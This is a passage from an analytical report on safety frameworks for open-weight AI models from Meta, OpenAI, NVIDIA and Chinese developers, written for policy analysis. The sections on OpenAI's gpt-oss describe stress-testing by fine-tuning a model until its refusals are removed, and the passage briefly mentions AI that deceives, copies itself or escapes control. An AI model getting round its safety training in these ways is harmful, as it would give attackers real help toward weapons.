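Real attempts are not independent, because a model may refuse some questions every time and answer others every time. The calculation still shows why a refusal rate cannot be the only protection. A host can notice someone who keeps asking for help with a pathogen and block them after the second attempt, but nobody counts the attempts on a private copy.

Meta calls the BioTIER figures illustrative and says it may raise them for more capable models or riskier deployments. In practice, the assistant based on Muse Spark did much better than those figures, refusing 98 percent of the requests in one set of biological tests. But a higher figure would not solve the problem for open weights, because even a 99 percent refusal rate on the official version is almost no evidence of how a copy that someone has trained to comply would behave.

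The refusal rate is still informative about people who use the model unmodified, including customers of companies that host the official version and people who ask for something dangerous on impulse. Refusals probably prevent some ordinary harm among these users. But Meta's framework concerns catastrophes, and people prepared to spend months on a biological weapon are likely to look for a version that doesn't refuse.

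The 40 percent requirement could be useful if Meta's typical set of attacks included retraining. On the outside evidence so far, few open models, if any, would then meet it. If the set includes only cleverly worded requests, the requirement has little bearing on an open release. Meta does not define the set in the framework, but it promises to list and justify the attacks in its preparedness reports.

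### OpenAI's worst-case test

A developer can avoid the problem by asking whether the model would be dangerous with no safeguards. OpenAI tried this before it released gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) argued that the usual practice of reporting how often an open model refuses has a key flaw, because it covers only the version the developer releases.

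The team imagined an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, who could not build a comparable model from scratch but could retrain an existing one. The researchers played that role with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models. They first trained it to comply with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero while preserving its general abilities. They then trained one copy to do as well as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and another to solve hacking puzzles.

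OpenAI compared the results with the "High" level in its safety framework. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI also compared the retrained model with o3, a closed model that the company had rated below High. In biology, it added a comparison with three open models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

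Refusal tests can be very misleading, as one biology result shows. The official version of gpt-oss scored zero on a set of long questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them. The retrained version scored above the human expert baseline of about 20 percent.

The model did less well on practical laboratory problems. Even after extra training on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, it fell short of human experts. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and scored below it on the others. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests and found that on average the retrained model did about as well as o3. It scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

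Retraining made little difference in cybersecurity. The model already answered every request in those tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Its failures came mostly from poor planning and clumsy use of tools. It scored below o3 on the puzzles, and neither model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b stayed below High in both areas even after this training. The company also judged that the model would not significantly advance the biological abilities of open models, and it published the weights on August 5, 2025.

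### What the test can and cannot show

The method doesn't count safeguards that users can remove, so it is a better basis for deciding on an open release than any refusal rate. But it only estimates the worst case, and a more skilled or better-funded attacker might do better. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small, their supporting software was simple, and training on more biological texts might have added knowledge the model lacked. Most of their tests were harmless stand-ins for steps in an attack, so they did not measure how much the model would help real people carry one out.

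The estimate also reflects only the methods known when it was made. Researchers will find better ways to improve existing models, and anyone who kept the gpt-oss weights can apply them.

Transformer criticized OpenAI's approach as a moving target that the company set without outside oversight. The complaint about a moving target is fair for the comparison with other open models, because rivals' releases within a few weeks made gpt-oss look less new. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found the retrained gpt-oss generally better. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out while the work was under way. OpenAI added them and found that they matched gpt-oss closely enough that it was not a significant advance. However, OpenAI did not retrain the rival models, so it probably underestimated them and made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. The finding that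 gpt-oss stayed below High did not depend on this comparison.

The complaint about oversight is only partly right, because outside reviewers could improve the study but had no power to stop the release. OpenAI showed a draft and unpublished details of its methods to SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the researcher Daniel Kang. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they considered most urgent. As a result, it added a new test and training data on laboratory mistakes.

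Wallace and colleagues share the concern that small increases in risk can add up over many releases, and they want developers to consider absolute risk too. They also expected the method to stop producing reassuring results. They wrote that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach High, and developers would need new ways to prevent harmful retraining.

Muse Spark Open may be a case of this kind. OpenAI could release gpt-oss without relying on refusals because it had rated the model below High even without them. Meta probably could not release its model on that basis, given the earlier ratings of the Muse Spark family. If so, Meta was relying on the extra safety training it gave the open version to do what the defenses in the Waterloo study mostly failed to do.

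Meta might have reached its decision another way, by removing dangerous knowledge from the model or by concluding that Muse Spark Open was no longer a material factor because attackers already had equally capable open models. A high refusal rate would not support either claim. Meta would need to show that the removed knowledge stays out after determined retraining, or compare its model with the other open models after retraining them in the same way, which OpenAI did not attempt.

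## Who decides, and how much discretion does leadership keep?

Someone has to judge whether a safeguard will survive retraining, or whether a model is a "material factor" in an attack. Under Meta's April 2026 framework, the company's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, makes every major decision, alone or with others, from a model's first risk rating to changes in the framework. He also helps lead the division that builds the models. Meta has named its decision-makers and added internal checks since 2025, but it has not clearly given anyone else the power to stop a release that Wang wants.

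### A release decision, step by step

Wang shares most of the decisions with the Director of Alignment and Risk, whom he supervises. Meta divides the work as follows.

| Decision | Who advises or reviews | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is the model before safeguards? | Meta's experts and company leaders, with outside experts "where appropriate" | The chief AI officer and the director |
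| How much risk remains with safeguards? | The research or product teams involved, with other reviewers "as needed" | Nobody separately; the assessment informs the next decision |
| Can Meta deploy the model? | "Relevant teams" | Either officer, according to one passage; the chief AI officer must approve, according to another |
| Can Meta change the framework? | Nobody named | Both officers confirm the change |

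Meta's two passages on deployment are hard to reconcile. In describing the process, Meta writes that the chief AI officer "or" the director will ask for more testing, require more safeguards or approve the model, so either could approve a release alone. But its section on accountability requires the chief AI officer's approval for every release. Neither passage requires the director's agreement.

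The director has more influence over the initial rating and changes to the framework, because Meta gives those tasks to both officers. If both must agree, the director could reject a rating that seemed too low. But Meta doesn't explain what happens when they disagree, and the director would be opposing a supervisor. The chief AI officer must also ensure that the director has enough staff, money and computing power, which protects the director's work in principle but makes the director depend on the person whose decisions may need challenging.

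Suppose Meta plans to publish the weights of a high-risk model. The director finds that a week of retraining removes the safeguards, but the chief AI officer considers that attack unrealistic. The chief AI officer could approve the release under either passage. Outsiders might never learn of the dispute, because Meta does not promise to include dissenting views in its preparedness reports.

Wang would also face pressure from Meta's own announcements. Huxiu's Chinese news report *扎克伯格发长文定义Meta的AI路线图* (2026) says the head of Meta's AI division announced in August that an open version of Muse Spark 1.2 was coming. Under the April rules, Wang would help rate that model's risk and decide whether to release it, and refusing would mean withdrawing a public promise.

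Meta's description of the process does not mention its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, so it is unclear whether he can overrule Wang in either direction.

The 2025 version was vaguer. Meta did not name the members of its "leadership team" or its "senior-level decision-makers", or specify who would approve changes to the framework. Since April 2026, outsiders have at least known which executives to hold responsible. They can't tell whether the decision became more or less independent, because Meta never disclosed who belonged to the 2025 team.

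### Phrases that leave room for judgment

Several phrases in the April text determine how much freedom these officers have.

| Phrase | What it applies to | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| "Acceptable levels" | Continuing to develop a critical model | Meta can decide how much catastrophic risk to accept, unless a stricter passage elsewhere applies |
| "Technically feasible and commercially practicable" | Protecting a critical model's weights from theft | Meta can leave out protections that cost too much or slow the business too much |
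| "Sufficient mitigations" | Deploying a high or critical model | Meta can decide when it has done enough to reduce the risk to moderate |
| "Where appropriate" and "as needed" | Consulting outside experts and additional reviewers | Meta can do without them |
| "Non-material" modifications | Altered versions of a model Meta has already rated | Meta can keep the old rating and skip a new report |

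The words "commercially practicable" also appeared in the 2025 version. In both versions, Meta uses them to qualify its commitment at the critical level, but at the high level it promises protection without mentioning cost. Read literally, this wording could let Meta guard its most dangerous weights less strictly than less dangerous ones. A more charitable explanation is that Meta expects critical models to attract the most capable thieves, such as foreign intelligence services, and does not want to promise protection it may be unable to provide.

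Meta also loosened the rules on who may use a dangerous model inside the company. In 2025 it limited access to "a small number of experts" for a critical model and to "a core research team" for a high-risk one. In 2026 it promised only "heightened access controls" for both and did not specify who could have access.

The rule on modifications could matter more as Meta releases new versions faster. Many small changes, each too minor to count as material, could add up to a much more capable model. Meta requires at least equivalent safeguards on a modified model, and a new report when changes materially increase dangerous capabilities. These requirements limit the problem, but Meta still decides which changes are material.

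Meta reduced its discretion in one respect. In April it removed the 2025 sentence about weighing risks and benefits for models below the critical level, but kept a general section on the importance of considering benefits. It also wrote that other factors may affect the final decision on a moderate-risk model, so the officers can hold back a model that passes every test.

### From "stop" to "develop with mitigations"

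In April 2026 Meta replaced the words "stop development" at the critical level with "develop with mitigations". It also removed the introduction's promise to stop developing a critical model whose risk it could not mitigate. The introduction now commits Meta only to following the measures in its table of thresholds. That table allows development to continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels".

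A later passage is much stricter, and under it Meta would still have to pause work on a critical model. Meta promises to continue developing such a model only after it has completed its risk assessments and has implemented and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. It adds that the security such a model requires is "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because developers need broad access to the weights.

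The 2026 passage is stricter than the 2025 rule in one respect. Meta must have implemented and tested adequate mitigations before it resumes development, whereas in 2025 it only had to have "identified" them. The 2026 trigger is also broader, so the rule should apply to more models.

But Meta does not explain whether the passage or the table prevails if they conflict. An executive who wanted to continue could cite the table to argue that a risk above moderate was acceptable while the model stayed inside the company, and someone who wanted to pause could cite the later passage. The change therefore weakened the halt mainly by letting the executives responsible for the model negotiate whether it applies.

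Other leading developers have also loosened their commitments. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 *AI Safety Index* found that Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally" if they approached their own danger limits. Anthropic once promised to pause whatever its rivals did, but now promises to consider pausing under conditions that depend on competitors. OpenAI can adjust its requirements in response to competitors. One reviewer judged that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.

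This comparison suggests that open-weight developers are not the only ones that write weak rules. The other three companies keep their most capable models on their own servers, and they also reduced their promises to stop.

The institute's reviewers make the broader complaint that "all the developers" have frameworks that need not apply strictly if competitors do not follow similar practices. This fits Meta less well, because its April text contains no such exception. Meta's condition for continuing to develop a critical model depends on the risk that the model poses, not on what competitors do. Competitors' models can still affect Meta's ratings through uplift studies.

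### Does immature science justify the discretion?

Meta's main defense is that nobody yet knows how to replace judgment with measurement. In 2025 Meta declined to set figures for uplift and wrote that no fixed set of scores could show whether a model had enough of the abilities needed for an attack, so it relied on "expert deliberation". In 2026 it still called evaluation a "nascent science" and declined to commit to a fixed set of tests.

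This defense has some force. A company that promised in 2025 to stop at a particular benchmark score might have found a year later that the score meant little, because models had seen the questions in training or the benchmark had become too easy. The 75 percent cutoff that Meta did adopt for simple hacking puzzles no longer distinguishes between leading models. A company with a fixed cutoff may also be tempted to stop looking for dangers once a model scores below it.

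Discretion can also lead to caution. Zuckerberg (2026) wrote in September that Meta had delayed shipping Muse "for several months" to work on safety and security, without saying which Muse product he meant. He said the company did this in its day-to-day work because it was "clearly the right thing". He also argued that liability for harm and users' reluctance to trust misaligned agents give every developer a strong reason to be careful. If so, executives may do more than their rules require. But he attributes the delay to executives' judgment rather than to a rule that would have forced less careful executives to delay too.

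The argument that the science is immature supports letting Meta use judgment, but not leaving that judgment to the chief AI officer. Even with today's tests and all its flexible wording, Meta could require the agreement of a risk officer who reports to the board, and it could also publish the reasons when its executives disagree.

Meta also describes its risk management as a "Lines of Defense" model, which is common in banking. Usually, business managers are responsible for the risks they take, separate risk and compliance staff challenge them, and internal auditors check both groups. The separation matters because people who benefit from a risk tend to underestimate it. Meta's director of risk reports to the executive in charge of AI, so this part of its model lacks that separation.

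### What the internal checks add

The April framework contains checks that the 2025 version lacked. Besides naming the director, Meta promised to review the framework at least every twelve months, whereas in 2025 it set no deadline. Meta must examine whether the rules are adequate and whether it has followed them. If it has reason to believe that the rules' adequacy or its own compliance has seriously weakened, it must update the framework sooner.

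Meta also promised to record each change and the reason for it in a change log, which makes quiet revisions harder. The log includes the move from "stop" to "develop with mitigations" but not the removal of the but-for test, so readers still have to compare the versions themselves.

Some checks apply to staff below the leadership. Meta withholds certain safety tests from the teams that train its models, which makes it harder for those teams to tailor a model to the tests. An internal governance group also periodically reviews the company's risk management and checks that product teams comply. These measures can catch mistakes and shortcuts by staff, but they offer less protection against a poor decision by the chief AI officer, who oversees the entire evaluation and mitigation process.

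The whistleblower rules have a similar weakness. Employees will be able to report violations of the framework confidentially or anonymously, and Meta promises not to retaliate against those who report in good faith. But every report ultimately goes to the internal governance group, the chief AI officer and the director, so an employee who believes the chief AI officer approved a dangerous model would be complaining to that officer. Anonymity helps only if the details don't reveal who wrote the report, which they might if few people know about a particular test. In April, Meta was still developing the procedure.

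The Future of Life Institute considers Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable as written, but argues that Meta undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which bars a person from criticizing the company, and by suppressing dissent in other ways. Employees deciding whether to report a problem will probably consider how Meta has treated earlier critics as well as what the policy promises.

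The institute also urged Meta to set up a way to audit its framework. Zuckerberg has replied to general calls for outside scrutiny by saying that Meta already uses independent evaluators "in several areas". But an evaluator might measure how well a model can hack into a network, whereas an auditor would check whether Meta ran the required tests, assigned the rating that the results supported and installed the safeguards before launch. Of the four companies that weakened their pledges, Anthropic has gone furthest towards such audits by committing to outside reviews of whether it follows its own procedures.

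California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, adds some outside pressure by requiring large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company can still rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore discourages companies from breaking clear rules but does little to discourage them from writing vague ones or revising their frameworks.

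### The board and Zuckerberg's proposal

Meta's board had some responsibility for AI before the company wrote its first framework. Meta's *Privacy & Product Compliance Committee Charter* (2024) made a board committee responsible for overseeing product compliance, including in AI development. In 2025 the board reorganized its committees and created one for audit and privacy and another for risk and strategy, according to Quartr's *Meta Platforms (META) Proxy filing summary* (2026). Meta (2026) told shareholders in April that the risk and strategy committee oversees "core strategic business risks".

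In the April framework, Meta says the board oversees "product and regulatory compliance" but does not name a responsible committee or give the board a vote on any model. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticized Meta for giving the board no power over deployment.

In Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, dated August 10, 2026, Zuckerberg proposed to change this. He wrote that neither he nor anyone else should be the "sole decision-maker on how superintelligence is deployed". He said Meta was therefore "implementing" a structure in which its independent board would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them. He encouraged other companies to do the same, noting that the chief executives of all leading AI developers have extensive authority over releases.

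The first of these powers would be a real change, because the April framework lets Wang and the director revise the release rules themselves. If the board had to approve the criteria, Wang and the director could not loosen them just before a launch without persuading people outside the AI division.

The power to review releases is harder to assess, because Zuckerberg did not specify whether the review would come before a release or whether the board could block one. A review after release would come too late for open weights. The proposal also covers only releases, so executives would still decide whether to continue developing a critical model internally.

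Heath (2026), in *Zuckerberg on his pro-AI manifesto*, described the new body as an independent board committee that would approve the criteria and audit releases. He called it a meaningful check but pointed out that Zuckerberg's extra voting rights let him effectively choose the board. Heath thinks the test will be whether the committee can stop a release when commercial pressure is greatest.

Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), a notice to shareholders, reports that holding companies bearing Mark Zuckerberg's and his wife's names had about 56.1 percent of the votes on October 20. That day, those companies approved a new corporate charter in writing, without a shareholder meeting. The charter will create a class of non-voting shares. Meta can use them to raise money and pay employees without diluting existing votes, so Zuckerberg's majority is likely to last longer than it would if Meta issued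 voting shares.

According to the same notice, the new shares affected Zuckerberg's interests, so a special committee of directors without a personal stake reviewed the plan and unanimously recommended it. A safety committee could review releases in the same way. Its members would have legal duties to the company and all its shareholders, and a public resignation would embarrass Meta. But the special committee supported what the controlling shareholder wanted, so this example doesn't show what would happen if independent directors refused.

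Zuckerberg's views suggest when such a conflict might arise. In the August essay he warned that delaying American models "even by a month" could endanger the country's lead. He also wrote that if harmful biological or chemical misuse began to emerge, "we should adjust our strategy". A committee reviewing an open-weight model would have to act before such misuse emerged.

It is unconfirmed whether Meta has put the new structure in place, or whether the board reviewed Muse Spark Open before its release in October. The full evaluation report on that model could show whether the board did, because Meta promised in April that its preparedness reports would describe the internal process that led to each recommendation to deploy.

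## What binds open-weight developers other than Meta?

Very little obliges the other large open-weight developers to hold back a dangerous model. NVIDIA has published a safety framework, but it does not rule out release at any score. Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot are not known to have published one. Chinese law binds the four Chinese companies more firmly than a voluntary framework could, but it mainly concerns chatbot output shown to the Chinese public.

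| Developer | Published safety framework | Seoul commitments (2024) | Chinese industry commitments (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA (US) | Yes, applicable from August 2025 | Joined later | Not applicable |
| Mistral (France) | No full framework as of June 2026 | Signed | Not applicable |
| Z.ai (China) | None as of June 2026 | Signed, as Zhipu AI | Signed |
| Alibaba (China) | None as of June 2026 | Did not sign | Signed |
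| DeepSeek (China) | None as of June 2026 | Did not sign | Signed |
| Moonshot AI (China) | None as of December 2025 | Did not sign | Unconfirmed |

The June 2026 entries come from the Future of Life Institute, which did not rate NVIDIA or Moonshot. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, lists twelve companies that had frameworks in December 2025. Of the six developers, only NVIDIA is on the list. Whether any of the other five has published a framework since is unconfirmed.

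### NVIDIA's risk categories

NVIDIA, best known for its AI chips, also publishes a family of open-weight models called Nemotron. According to *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), the company scores each model during design from 1 to 5 on what it can do, where people will use it and how independently it acts. The highest of these scores becomes the model's risk category, from MR1 to MR5.

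| Category | Example abilities | Example uses | Independence | What NVIDIA requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR1 | Translation, object detection | Retail, or no intended industry | Answers requests only | Engineers document test results |
| MR2 | Text generation | Education, financial services | Predictable agent | Engineers document test results |
| MR3 | Molecule discovery | Healthcare, robotics | Unpredictable agent | Engineers also document safeguards, with periodic reviews |
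| MR4 | Many distinct abilities | Defense and security | Autonomous agent with human oversight | A detailed assessment and the approval of a business unit leader |
| MR5 | Many undefined abilities | None listed | Autonomous agent that needs no user approval | A detailed assessment and the approval of an independent committee, such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee |

A large language model fits several rows because it generates text, has many distinct abilities, and nobody has defined everything it can do. The highest score counts, so the model seems to belong in MR5. But NVIDIA associates MR5 with "frontier" models, which it defines as exceeding the most advanced models in existence, and it wrote in 2025 that it was not developing any.

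If a company is always slightly behind the leaders, its models could become far more dangerous each year and never count as frontier models under that definition, because the leaders' models would have improved too. Meta's 2025 framework at least covered models that matched the most advanced ones.

NVIDIA uses the word "frontier" more freely when describing its products than in its framework. In the model card for Nemotron 3 Ultra, released on June 4, 2026, NVIDIA (2026) calls the model "frontier-scale". In March, NVIDIA (2026) announced a coalition of developers, including Mistral, to build "open, frontier-level foundation models". Neither phrase necessarily means a model surpasses every other, so NVIDIA has not strictly contradicted its framework. But readers can't tell whether Nemotron 3 Ultra needed the committee's approval, a business leader's approval or neither.

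NVIDIA's categories also look too low for specialized biology models. It gives "molecule discovery" and healthcare as examples of MR3, a category for which it lists no approval by a senior manager or committee. On December 1, 2026, NVIDIA announced CodonFM 5B, an open model for designing new treatments, which seems to belong in MR3. There is no sign that CodonFM is dangerous, but a model that could design a more dangerous pathogen might start in the same category. NVIDIA reserves its stress tests against extreme scenarios for frontier models.

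### How NVIDIA scores a hazard

The detailed assessment gives each hazard a score from 1 to 64, calculated as

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability).

Frequency runs from 1 for a very low probability to 4 for a high one. Each of the other factors is 0.5, 1 or 2, and higher numbers mean the harm lasts longer, starts faster or is harder to detect or predict.

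In a sample assessment of a model that could spread disinformation, NVIDIA gives a score of 49 before safeguards and 5 afterwards. The formula cannot produce 49. The nearest possible score is 48, which a hazard gets if, for example, it is highly probable, permanent, instantaneous, hidden and spread evenly across the model's uses:

4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 1) = 48.

NVIDIA's sample safeguards are blocking harmful prompts, limiting how fast users can send requests, and adding an invisible watermark to the output. If they make the hazard very improbable, gradual and somewhat easier to detect, the score becomes

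1 × (2 + 0.5) × (1 + 1) = 5.

These safeguards can bring a score of 48 down to 5 only if they cut the probability from the highest level to the lowest. That is a lot to expect from a filter, even on NVIDIA's own servers. If someone downloads the weights and removes the safeguards, the score would stay close to 48. Simkin and colleagues acknowledge that there are fewer ways to reduce the risk of a downloadable model, but their sample assessment has no separate score for such a model.

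The formula has a more serious flaw, because it does not count how many people a hazard would hurt. Severity depends only on how long the harm lasts and how quickly it starts, so one death and a million deaths are equally "permanent". A very improbable hazard also cannot score more than 16, even with the maximum for every other factor. A small chance of an engineered pandemic could therefore score the same as a frequent software fault that comes and goes:

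1 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 4 × (1 + 1) × (1 + 1) = 16.

NVIDIA could reply that it never meant the score to measure catastrophe precisely. Simkin and colleagues write that an individual score provides little insight, and that comparing scores across models and hazards is more useful. Such comparisons may help engineers choose between safeguards for a warehouse robot, but they don't help anyone decide whether a model is too dangerous to publish, because they leave out how large the disaster would be.

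### Could the method stop a release?

NVIDIA's staff could stop a release, but the scoring would never require them to. NVIDIA links the risk category to a "maximum permissible harm" but doesn't say what that maximum is. It compares the risk that remains after safeguards with the initial risk and records any trade-offs. A drop in a hazard's score from 64 to 40 could therefore look like a success.

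The people who approve the assessment can refuse a release. For an MR5 model, NVIDIA requires approval from an independent committee, which is more than Meta required in its April 2026 framework. NVIDIA also says its separate risk teams can intervene in development and launch decisions. But it does not specify who sits on the committee, what the committee must consider or what result should lead to a refusal. For an MR4 model, the leader of a business unit decides, and that person may well want the model released.

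NVIDIA also lets a model move from MR5 to MR4 if the company tests it for a well-defined use and then technically restricts it to that use. The restriction could work in a car or a hospital device, but users could remove it from an open-weight model. A cautious reviewer should therefore keep an open-weight model at MR5, although NVIDIA's rule does not require this.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* credits NVIDIA's framework with conditions for halting development, but not capability thresholds or conditions for halting deployment. Even the credit for development is generous, because in the framework Simkin and colleagues mention "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" without saying when a pause would be necessary.

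NVIDIA makes two firmer promises about frontier models. If a model shows frontier capabilities before deployment, the company will initially give only essential staff access to the weights. It will also restrict retraining without safeguards in NeMo Customizer, its own retraining software. The first promise could delay a release, but the second would do little once the weights are published, since people can retrain the model with other software.

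NVIDIA's list of frontier hazards covers cyberattacks, manipulation, large-scale discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It is broader than Meta's in some respects but omits loss of control. NVIDIA's suggested tests are also immature. For example, it proposes adapting MoleculeNet, a public collection of chemistry tasks, to test whether a model can generate toxic compounds.

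### Safeguards left to the users

Since October 2026 NVIDIA has done more to help businesses manage open-model risks themselves. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) introduced guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA that includes a list of risks, tests and controls. *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the guidance urges organizations to check where a model came from and add their own safety controls. In December NVIDIA followed the guidance with the Model Risk Bench, a framework to help businesses assess and address model risk.

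This help is useful because businesses often know more than the developer about how their staff and customers will use a model. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) suggests how much a business might gain. The company gave an open NVIDIA model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, extra safety training and tested it on 500 dangerous requests. Its risk score (lower is better) fell from 25.8 to 15.3 with the model's reasoning mode on, and from 56.4 to 38.1 with it off. With reasoning on, the model's refusal rate for harmless requests also rose, from 8.0 to 12.5 percent.

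Scale AI sells such training, so it has an interest in showing that the original model needed improvement. Still, the results suggest that NVIDIA could have published a safer version. In a separate experiment, Scale AI trained another Nemotron model to decline inappropriate requests to profile people 59 percent of the time, up from 8 percent. The training took 27 hours of processor time and cost about $186. Attackers may be able to retrain a model just as cheaply, and they will not follow guidance for businesses, so neither the training nor the guidance replaces a rule about what NVIDIA may publish.

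### Mistral and the Chinese developers

Mistral and Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments, unlike DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Sixteen months after the February 2025 deadline for publishing a framework, the Future of Life Institute was still urging both to publish a full one. Mistral has also signed the European Union's code of practice, which requires developers of the most capable models to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, so it may have an unpublished framework.

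The Chinese industry commitments are less specific. Seventeen companies signed them in December 2024 through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a government-backed body. They promised to set up safety teams, try to break their own models' safeguards, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models, and study the risks of advanced AI. They did not promise to set thresholds or to withhold a model that crossed one, so a company could keep every promise and still publish any model.

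Some of these developers do report safety tests, mostly of how a model answers harmful requests:

- DeepSeek added safety results for its R1 model when *Nature* published its paper on the model in September 2025. It rated R1's built-in safety as roughly average among leading models, and better with the filters on DeepSeek's own service. It acknowledged that people could weaken the public model's protections by training it further.
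- Moonshot tested Kimi K2 in July 2025 with disguised and repeated requests for help with crimes, including chemical and biological weapons. The model was much easier to manipulate in long conversations than with simple requests.
- Z.ai tested GLM-4.5, a model from the same summer, on multiple-choice questions about subjects such as ethics, privacy, health and illegal activities.
- Alibaba has disclosed more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to pursue unintended goals, according to the Future of Life Institute. It divides safety work between the team that builds its Qwen models and a company-wide security team.

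These tests are useful, and DeepSeek was candid about their main limitation. But they provide little evidence of how much a retrained copy would help an attacker, which OpenAI tried to estimate before publishing gpt-oss. The companies may have tested their later models more thoroughly, but in June 2026 the institute's reviewers gave Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai failing grades for risk assessment.

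### A Chinese framework with red lines

Chinese developers could adopt a much stricter framework written in China. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. It is meant for developers of general-purpose models and covers misuse, loss of control, accidents and wider harm to society.

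The framework has two kinds of threshold. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks a risk that the developer should not accept. They divide models into three zones:

| Zone | Meaning | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below the yellow line | Deploy normally and keep monitoring |
| Yellow | Past the yellow line but not the red | Strengthen safeguards and control the deployment |
| Red | Past the red line | Suspend development, deployment or both |

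To place a model in a zone, the developer considers where it will run, who or what could cause harm, and whether the model's abilities make that harm possible. This suits open weights well, at least in principle, because the same model could be in a lower zone when it runs on a company's servers than when anyone can download it.

The laboratory tested Chinese and Western models against these thresholds in a companion report. None crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or for uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion. For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone too.

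The yellow results would be awkward for an open-weight developer, because the framework calls for controlled deployment in the yellow zone, which open weights do not allow. The models tested included open ones from DeepSeek and Alibaba, and a strict reader might conclude that the weights of some of these models should not have been released. A developer could reply that failing to rule out a risk is not the same as finding one, and that the laboratory called for more detailed assessment before drawing conclusions about biology and chemistry.

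No developer outside the laboratory is known to have adopted the framework. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek could have done so by publicly promising to follow it, but eleven months later the Future of Life Institute found no published framework at any of them. AI45Lab, the Shanghai laboratory's safety group, still publishes the framework, the companion report and another safety evaluation with deployment recommendations. The laboratory can at least apply the framework to its own open models.

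### Do Chinese regulations make frameworks unnecessary?

Defenders of the Chinese companies can argue that the companies need no voluntary framework because they answer to the government. Alibaba cannot change Chinese law the way Meta can change its own rules. Regulators can keep a service off the market or order a company to change it, and a company cannot use a competitor's conduct as an excuse. Chinese regulation is therefore stronger than any framework discussed here in that the government, rather than the company, decides.

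China's main regulation on generative AI, in force since August 2023, may not cover publishing weights for foreigners to download. It applies to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempts research and products that the Chinese public cannot use. Covered services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities.

A technical standard sets out what the assessment should test. The current version, in effect since November 2025, lists 31 risks, including political subversion, terrorism, discrimination, violations of privacy and unreliable answers. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers to a sample of them must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a separate set of questions it should not answer.

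These are clear, measurable requirements, unlike NVIDIA's. They also affect open models indirectly. The 2024 version of the standard required a company that built a public service on someone else's model to use a registered one, so a developer that wanted Chinese businesses to use its open model had good reason to register it.

But the standard tests answers, and it tests them before anyone has retrained the model. Its coverage of catastrophic risks is thin:

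| Risk | What Chinese rules do | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Criminal and biosecurity laws punish people who make them; chatbots must not promote terrorism | A required test of how much a model would help an attacker |
| Cyberattacks | Cybersecurity and criminal laws punish attackers | A level of hacking ability at which a developer must withhold the weights |
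| Loss of control | Official guidance warns about it | A binding test or threshold |
| Retrained copies abroad | Little or nothing | Any way to recall or monitor them |

Chinese officials know about these risks. The 2024 standard told companies to pay attention to AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to AI's possible use in making biological weapons. Version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, also discusses weapons and loss of human control. The framework is only guidance, and a company that ignores it does not break a specific rule.

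The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticized companies that defer entirely to the government on the risks of highly advanced AI for "complete passivity". That is fair where the law has no requirement, because a company cannot defer to a rule that does not exist. The law does constrain these companies, but it gives them much stronger reasons to control what their chatbots say in China than to withhold a model that would be useful to a bioterrorist elsewhere.

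### Does a weak framework differ from none?

NVIDIA's framework probably has little effect on whether the company publishes a model. Like DeepSeek, NVIDIA can publish a very capable model without exceeding any limit it has publicly set, and neither company is known to have withheld a model's weights because of a safety rule. If NVIDIA's committee approved a dangerous model, an outsider could call the decision unwise but could not show that it broke the framework.

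A weak framework can still help inside the company. It gives staff a reason to write down hazards, and an engineer who is worried about a model can insist on the required assessment. A detailed record may also make executives more careful, since it could be used in court after an accident. Stelling and colleagues similarly suggest that, across the industry, current frameworks are better for improving companies' own risk management than for holding them to account.

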